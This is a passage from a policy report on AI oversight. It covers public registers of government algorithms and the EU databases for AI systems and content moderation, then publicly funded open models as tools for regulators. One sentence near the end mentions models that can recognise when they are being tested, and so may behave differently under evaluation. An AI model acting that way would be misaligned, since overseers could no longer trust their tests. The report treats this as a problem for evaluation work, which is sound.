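| Risk assessment | "Minimal concerns of discrimination", with a link to a fairness assessment | The assessment's detailed results |
| Contact | The team and the post responsible | The name of the person in the post |

An overseer can therefore learn, without a formal request, who owns the system, whether a supplier is involved, whether a person makes the final decision and how a claimant can appeal. For the hiring program, the supplier field would be the most useful, because an authority that found a fault in one body's system could search for other bodies with the same supplier.

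The department withheld 17 of the 51 fields, citing the Freedom of Information Act's law enforcement exemption. Withholding some of them is reasonable, because a fraudster who knew which details raised the score could change those details. It is harder to see how knowing the number of requests the model checks would help a fraudster. The campaign group Big Brother Watch estimates in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model profiled about one million people in a year.

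The performance figure also doesn't show how many of the people referred by the model made legitimate requests. If officials would reject 5% of randomly chosen requests, they would reject about 15% of those the model refers, and about 85 of every 100 people referred would have made a legitimate request. If they would reject 20% of randomly chosen requests, they would reject about 60% of those referred, and only about 40 of every 100 people would have made a legitimate request. An overseer cannot tell from the entry which rate is closer to the truth. The department does report that legitimate requests flagged by the model take a median of one day longer to pay than those approved automatically.

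According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the linked fairness assessment shows that the model was more likely to refer people from outside the UK than British nationals. This does not prove discrimination, since the rate of fraud might differ between the groups, but an official who read only the register entry would not know there was a difference to investigate.

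### Voluntary and compulsory registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in September 2020 with a handful of systems each, and no law required them to list more. *Dutch Comfort* (2021), by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, argued that such registers could make AI in public services look harmless while leaving out the most contested uses. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022. It had several hundred entries by 2024, but public bodies still had no general legal duty to register their systems.

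The British government published its standard in November 2021 and left it voluntary for more than two years, then made entries compulsory for government departments and many of the public bodies attached to them. *Public Sector* (Murray, 2025), a minister's answer to Parliament, dates the requirement to February 2024, while *Designing transparency for government AI*, on the OECD's website, dates it to 2025.

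The number of entries rose quickly afterwards:

| Date | Entries in the British register |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 6 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | Over 70 |
| April 2026 | 125 |
| August 2026 | 136 |

The first two figures come from Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which reports that bodies added 53 of the 59 entries in the previous 12 months. The July figure is from another parliamentary answer, Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*. The last is an outside count from Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which found entries from 73 bodies. Murray told Parliament in November 2025 that there were "over 36", about half the total Clark gave four months earlier. Murray may have been using an old figure, but the discrepancy suggests that even the department in charge did not follow the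 register closely.

The new duty probably caused much of the rise, though political pressure was growing at the same time. The duty covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The sanction for not complying is weak. A body seeking approval to spend money on a high-risk project must explain how it will meet the duty, but *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" will not lead to automatic rejection.

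The total also mixes very different systems. The register's front page, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists tools for assessing whether offenders will reoffend alongside a mortgage calculator and several chatbots. A department could add ten chatbots, leave out one system that decides who gets investigated, and still appear to have improved its record.

### Looking for missing entries

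An auditor needs a second list to find out what a register lacks. In Britain, the legal charity Public Law Project compiled one, *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). It had 41 tools in February 2023 and 55 by that October, when the official register still had no more than about six. Outsiders with no special access had thus found about nine times as many tools as public bodies had declared, though the comparison is rough because the charity included defence and policing, where official exemptions are common.

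The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered a system since registration became compulsory. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, accepted that government had not taken transparency seriously enough. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also complained of slow progress. By January 2025 there were only "a relative handful" of entries, according to Envirotec's *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI to support the public sector* (2025). That month Sarah Munby, the technology department's top official, told the committee there was "more to do on transparency", as Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reports.

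The government then promised to publish an entry for every relevant tool in its departments by the end of 2025. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says the government did so, and that this gives "a full picture" of central government. The promise covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it left out the other public bodies that have the same duty. A department that overlooked a system when it made its list could leave that system off the register and still keep the promise. An outside auditor would have to search contracts, job advertisements and court papers to find it.

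Auditors in other countries have made similar comparisons. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they had, and they named 433. Only 5% of these, about 22 systems, were in the national register. The share was low partly because registration was voluntary, but the register would still have been a misleading guide to the government's use of AI. In the US, the Government Accountability Office reviewed the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of them.

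Australia relies on statements that each agency publishes on its own website. The government counted 92 agencies as bound by the policy and compliant, but outside researchers could not find statements for 30 bodies that the policy might cover. Few of the statements they found had the prominent link that the government recommends. Separately, Australia's information commissioner found that 10 of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions did not mention this in the information they must publish, according to MLex's *43% of Australian government agencies don't mention automated decision-making* (2026).

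With two lists, an auditor can also estimate how many tools are on neither. Suppose a register has 60 tools, journalists have found 40, and 20 are on both lists. The register contains half of the journalists' tools, so if their list is a fair sample, it contains about half of all tools. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20, or 120. The two lists together have 80 different tools, so about 40 are on neither.

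The estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent. Departments may be slowest to register the controversial systems that journalists look for hardest, which would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. If departments register a tool because a newspaper has exposed it, the estimate is too low.

### The EU database for high-risk systems

The AI Act creates an EU-wide register of high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the Commission must maintain this database, which is to be mostly public, easy to search and machine-readable. Article 49 requires vendors to register a system before they sell it and public bodies to register their use of it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that other users do not have to register.

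This means the small authority could look up the hiring program's vendor and find a city council that uses the program, but not the 200 private employers that also use it. If the program proved faulty, the authority would have to get the list of customers from the vendor.

Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section with fewer details, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, under *Article 49, EU AI Act*. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supplies, go into national registers instead.

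The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 also changed what some vendors must register. A vendor whose system falls under one of the listed high-risk uses can still claim that the system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The original Act required the vendor to register this claim. The Commission proposed dropping the requirement, which industry welcomed and civil society groups criticised as a loophole, as IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports. Legislators kept the requirement but shortened the form, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*.

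The European Union deleted two of the form's nine items: a short summary of why the vendor considered the system exempt, and the list of member states where it was on sale. If a vendor claims that its program merely sorts job applications into folders, a small authority will be able to see which exemption the vendor chose, but not the reasoning behind it or whether the program is on sale in the authority's country. The authority can still demand the vendor's full assessment, but it must first suspect the product and then make a formal request, which is the work that a register should save.

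The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* isn't open yet. In August 2026 its welcome page was still marked "POC", the usual abbreviation for proof of concept. Henning (2026) reports in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission won't establish the register until the second half of 2027.

The start date of the duty to register is less clear. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty is in the fifth. Henning points out that vendors might therefore have had to register by 2 August 2026, in a database that did not exist. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act as a whole gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for hiring systems and the other listed uses. This is probably the better reading, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of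 the postponed sections.

Because of the exemption for systems already on sale, the new database could start without many of the programs that employers use most.

### Auditing millions of entries a day

The EU already runs a much larger register, the Commission's public Transparency Database, under the Digital Services Act. Whenever an online platform removes a post, restricts its visibility or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy, without personal data, to the database. The largest platforms began submitting statements in September 2023 and most others in February 2024. Small firms are exempt. Each statement records the restriction, the rule the user broke, the type of content and whether software detected the problem or made the decision.

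*The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), by Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci, examines all 353 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. At ten seconds each, checking one day's statements would take about 1,300 people a working day, so only software can audit a register of this size.

The three researchers compared the platforms' statements with each other and with the transparency reports the platforms had published separately. Much of the data was inconsistent, and X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. X reported in the database that it used no automation, although its own transparency report described software that detected posts that broke its rules. The researchers also blamed the database's design, which did not always suit what platforms needed to report.

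Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs found the same oddity when they analysed 156 million statements from two months for *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). They also found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. X may have moderated far less or reported far less of what it did, and it is impossible to tell which from the database alone. One of the most common reasons platforms gave was that content fell outside the scope of their service, which explains almost nothing about what was wrong with it.

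A third audit, *Automated Transparency* (2024) by Rishabh Kaushal, Jacob van de Kerkhof and colleagues, explains why platforms can enter so little. It combined a legal analysis with a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023, and concluded that the form left platforms wide discretion and that compliance was still a problem. A platform can fill in every compulsory field and still choose the vaguest category each time.

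These audits covered the database's first months, when some problems were likely. But a later study by Gautam Kishore Shahi and colleagues, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), found that many of the problems had persisted. It analysed 1.58 billion statements from eight months around the European Parliament election of June 2024 and found no significant change in how platforms moderated content. The researchers could not tell whether the platforms had done nothing special for the election or whether the database was too crude to show it. In July 2025 the Commission aligned the database's categories with those in the platforms' reports, which should make the two easier to compare.

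In December 2025 the Commission also fined X €120 million under the same law, partly because of faults in the company's public archive of advertisements. British departments face no comparable penalty for a bad register.

### Who uses the entries

There are few clear cases of someone finding a harmful system by reading its register entry. The problem researchers found when they studied the Transparency Database was mainly with the platforms' reporting. In Britain, missing entries have been at least as useful to critics as published ones.

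In January 2025 someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions for a list of the AI tools it planned to register, and for any assessment of why it had not complied. The case reached the ICO, which regulates information rights. In March an MP asked when the entry for the Advances model would appear. The minister's reply (Western, 2025, *Department for Work and Pensions*) gave no date, and the department published the entry more than eight months later. Before registration became compulsory, the department could have answered that it did not have to publish anything.

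The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who live in Britain, had heard concerns that the model might discriminate by nationality. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA lists the register entry among its sources of assurance and closes the case without further action. Its main evidence came from a visit to the department, where officials showed it classified information indicating that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor.

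The watchdog could not have answered its question from the register entry, because the department had withheld the relevant fields. The assurance is also limited, because a model that never receives a person's nationality can still refer more foreigners if it uses details correlated with nationality. The fairness assessment's comparison of who was referred is better evidence of whether this happens than a list of the model's inputs.

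Filling in entries takes fairly little time in comparison. If each entry takes 40 hours, including approval by lawyers and security staff, the 136 British entries would have taken 5,440 hours, or a little over three years of one person's work, divided among 73 bodies. If answering a formal request takes a department 10 hours, an entry makes up for the time spent on it once it has made four requests unnecessary. An entry for a fraud model could reach that point within months if it contained the answers people wanted, but one for a mortgage calculator may never reach it.

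Bodies can also save work by sharing a format. Estonia's government has translated and tested the British standard instead of designing a form from scratch. If several countries used the same fields, an overseer could search all their registers for one vendor.

The greater drawback may be the risk of helping fraudsters or hackers, which is the usual reason for withholding fields. The EU database's restricted section avoids this by letting authorities read entries that the public cannot. If Britain had such a section, the Independent Monitoring Authority might have looked up the model's inputs there instead of arranging a visit, and every other watchdog with the same question could do the same.

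## Publicly funded open models as instruments of oversight

An overseer could learn from a complete register entry what a system is for and who supplied it, but not why the model inside it behaves as it does. To study that, the overseer needs a model it can examine freely. Developers of fully open models publish the training data and code as well as the weights, or trained parameters, and public money has helped pay for several such models. An overseer could use one to check its own tests, trace an answer back to training text, or read documents without depending on a firm it oversees. So far, the published uses are mostly in translation and research.

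### Checking a test on a known model

The simplest check requires only a model's weights. The small authority could briefly train a downloaded model on shortlisting decisions that favour men, producing a practice hiring program like the one suggested for comparing laboratories. If the authority's paired applications revealed the bias, it could save the trained model and repeat the test whenever someone updated the testing software. If the score changed by more than chance would explain, the software would be the likely cause, because the model could not have changed.

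The authority also needs the training data to know whether a model has already seen the test. Suppose a model's training data contain 60 of a test's 200 questions. The model answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the other 140, so it scores 70.5% overall, which is all the authority would see if it had only the weights. With the training data, it could find and exclude those 60 questions and get a score of 60%. The authority could also use this model to try out a method for detecting memorised questions. If the method picked out most of the 60, the authority would have some reason to trust it on a commercial model whose training data are secret.

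Small models can help check translated tests. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes models with 2 billion parameters that researchers can use to understand how popular tests work in different languages. Suppose the Finnish model scores 26% on a test of 500 four-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. If similar models score 40% on the same test in their own languages, a Finnish speaker should check the translation for errors.

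### Tracing an answer to training text

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, has built a tool that finds passages of a model's answer in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give the example of an answer stating that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A passage cannot continue past the end of a sentence or begin in the middle of a word.
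2. It keeps the most distinctive passages. To rank them, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and prefers the lowest results, which usually belong to long passages with unusual words. It keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents that contain each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and extracts that come from the same document.
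5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the user's question and the whole answer.

The user sees the Space Needle phrase highlighted, opens a document that contains it, and can usually follow a link to the original web page to judge whether the source is reliable.

The largest model OLMoTrace supported in 2025 had 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in 3.2 billion documents. OLMoTrace can search this data in about 4.5 seconds because its makers sorted every position in it in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool can then look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the positions left to search, so about 42 are enough to narrow 4.6 trillion down to one.

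Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer. The model might have written the same sentence about the Space Needle without that page in its training data. The tool also finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens but fell far behind another method on passages longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match. Hiring bias would be even harder to trace, since a model might learn to prefer men from millions of sentences without repeating any of them.

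Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training, can help trace faults like this. An authority could run its paired applications on each checkpoint to see when the gap between men and women first appeared. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) points out that training logs can then suggest which changes to investigate, but that establishing a cause would take controlled experiments. For example, researchers could train two copies from the last checkpoint without the gap, leaving out the suspicious documents for one of them. This requires a fully open model and a lot of computing power.

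These findings would apply directly to the hiring program only if the vendor had built it on the same open model. For a closed model, they would show only how such a fault might arise. OLMoTrace's core code is open, and the tool can work with any model if the operator has all the training data. A regulator could learn the tool's weaknesses on a public model and then ask a company to run it on private data, without the data leaving the company.

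### Reading documents and logs

An overseer that wants an assistant for reading documents needs only a model's weights. If a small authority runs the model on its own computers, the vendor's trade secrets stay on those computers and no AI company can see what its officials ask. Inspect Evals, by contrast, relies on Anthropic's Claude to review new tests, including tests that others may run on Claude.

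A model downloaded from a company would also keep the documents private, and the company could not withdraw it. But the company would still have chosen how to train the model, so an authority investigating it should use a model from someone else. Full openness adds less here, though it would help researchers find out why the assistant kept making the same mistake.

The computers do not have to be very large. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory, which one good graphics card can hold. A model with 70 billion takes up about 140 gigabytes and needs several cards.

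The quality of the answers is a bigger obstacle. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, had mixed results when the Zurich digital agency Liip tried it in a search tool that answers residents' questions. The latest version gave more useful answers than the first and was more likely to decline when it lacked information. It still lagged behind commercial models in faithfulness, meaning how fully the available sources support each part of an answer. Some mistakes were not caused by the model. In one case, the search software failed to pick the latest source on Zurich's population. Liip had not used Apertus in any client's project.

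Suppose an official would need ten hours to read a vendor's documentation, and the model reduces it to 40 statements with page references. Checking each statement takes three minutes, or two hours for all 40, so the official saves eight hours even if several statements turn out to be wrong. But checking the statements won't show whether the model left out an important passage. Before relying on the model, the official should read a few documents in full and count the important passages it missed.

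### Three public projects

| | Apertus | Olmo | OpenEuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the national supercomputing centre | Ai2 | 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres |
| Parameters | 8 billion and 70 billion, plus 16 compact models | 7 billion and 32 billion (Olmo 3) | 9 billion |
| Latest language model | Apertus 1.5, July 2026 | Olmo Hybrid, March 2026 | Prelude 9B, December 2026 |
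| What is public | Weights, data, code and training details | Weights, data, code, checkpoints and logs | Weights, code, checkpoints, logs and most of the data |

The team trained Apertus on Alps, the supercomputing centre's public machine. The centre's announcement of the new version doesn't state the cost (CSCS, 2026). Ibrahim reports that Apertus takes up a significant share of the public computing available, and that not everyone agrees with this allocation. At the launch, Public AI promised in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* that a technical report and intermediate checkpoints would follow within weeks.

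Olmo has both public and private funding. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million project to build open models and computing for science. The chip maker Nvidia provides $77 million, and the US National Science Foundation provides the rest. Ai2's main backer is a foundation created under the instructions of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* presents the 32-billion-parameter version as the first fully open reasoning model of its size or larger. In October 2026 Ai2 released new software for training larger models.

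OpenEuroLLM is a €37.4 million project partly funded by the EU, according to ELLIS's *OpenEuroLLM*. Its first official model, announced in OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, is not yet fully open. The consortium is still preparing to publish the data from the last phase of training, about 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens. Until then, an auditor who searches the published data for a test question and finds nothing cannot rule out that the model saw it in training. Prelude also has not been trained to follow instructions and has no safety filters, so it cannot serve as an assistant. OpenEuroLLM warns against using it for high-stakes decisions and plans to release a version that follows instructions within weeks.

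### Use and aspiration

Translation is the best-documented government use of these models. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider, and its migration office benefits most. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, built a tool on Apertus that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts and finds politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements. Bajour doesn't use the tool to examine AI systems, but an auditor could use much the same tool to compare a vendor's claims over time.

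Researchers have made more use of full openness. Ai2 quotes Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, as saying that Olmo's openness made a study possible. The study linked differences in how models handle equivalent facts to how often names appear in the training data. Nobody could check that link without the data.

None of the examples from CSCS or Ibrahim involves a regulator, auditor or AI institute checking an AI system. This is only weak evidence that overseers don't use these models, because few would announce which program they use to read a document. But for now, the case for using them in oversight rests mostly on aspiration. CSCS says Apertus can support organisations' compliance efforts, and Ai2 argued in July 2026 that fully open models are essential to independent scrutiny.

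Government institutes use open-weight models from companies. The Network ran its joint tests on models from Meta, Mistral and Google, partly to find faults in its own methods, which is the first of the three uses. The institutes needed only the weights, and the companies had already paid to train the models. In other cases the institutes investigate the open model itself, as when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3.

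### The capability gap in December 2026

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a combined score from many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, covers only cybersecurity, though Epoch AI also tracks general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar estimate from the institute's own tests.

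| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | Whichever was best at the time | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

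The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities at different times. Barry's comparison came out before Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Kimi was 64 days behind on that date, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. The choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use, so the lag behind companies' unreleased models is longer.

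Companies built every open-weight model in the table, and publicly funded models are further behind. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in 2025. This is one person's estimate, and version 1.5 has since narrowed the gap. But the Apertus team's published results also show its largest original model well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. One reason is that the team trained it only on openly available data, while companies can also use licensed or undisclosed material.

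How much this matters depends on the use. A two-year-old model is good enough to show that a scoring program cuts off long answers. It is little help in checking a difficult hacking test, because a weak model would fail every task whether or not the tools worked. It also can't show whether a test still works on a model that can recognise when it is being tested. For reading documents, the official's count of missed passages is a better guide than any general ranking.

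### Public models, commercial access or staff

The best arguments for public models are independence and reproducibility. If the small authority fines the hiring vendor, the vendor's experts can download the same model and repeat any analysis the authority did with it. They could still do so years later, when a company might have retired a commercial model.

Independence has limits, however. Ai2 takes money from Nvidia, and GeekWire reported in March 2026 that Microsoft was hiring Ai2's former chief executive and a co-leader of the Olmo project. GeekWire also reported that Ai2's main backer was expected to favour practical applications over building open models. Overseers could keep using the Olmo models they had already downloaded, but might have to wait a long time for better ones.

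The money spent on these models could pay for oversight staff instead. Ai2's project costs about $30 million a year over five years, three times CAISI's reported annual allocation. At €100,000 per staff-year, OpenEuroLLM's budget would pay for 374 staff-years, or nearly 14 for each EU country. But governments fund these models mainly to support science, industry and their own languages, so cancelling them would not necessarily free any money for oversight. Overseers can use the models without paying to develop them, so they only have to decide whether running one is worth the cost.

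Commercial access is much cheaper than running a large open model if an authority reads documents only occasionally. Suppose it has 1,000 documents of 50,000 tokens each. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, a commercial model could read them all for $50. If a computer for a large open model cost $40,000, the authority would have to read 800,000 such documents to recover that cost, even if electricity and an engineer's time were free. A small authority should therefore probably buy commercial access for published material and use an open model, perhaps a compact one, for confidential files.

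A public model also cannot replace access to the commercial products that people use. An authority that can afford only one more expense would usually do better to hire an engineer, who could test those products and judge when a free model was good enough.

Several authorities could share the cost of a computer. CSCS already runs a similar shared service, which offers Apertus 1.5 to the centre's users and, through them, Swiss academics. Its announcement does not mention regulators, so a Swiss overseer might need a university partner. The EU's public supercomputers are a much larger resource. According to OpenEuroLLM (2025), the project received over 10 million hours of processor time on four of them, enough to run the 1,024 processors that trained Prelude for more than a year. One-thousandth of that, 10,000 hours, would run one processor continuously for almost 14 months. If governments reserved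 that much for market surveillance authorities, those authorities could run a compact model on confidential files without each buying a computer, provided that the computing centre kept each country's files separate.
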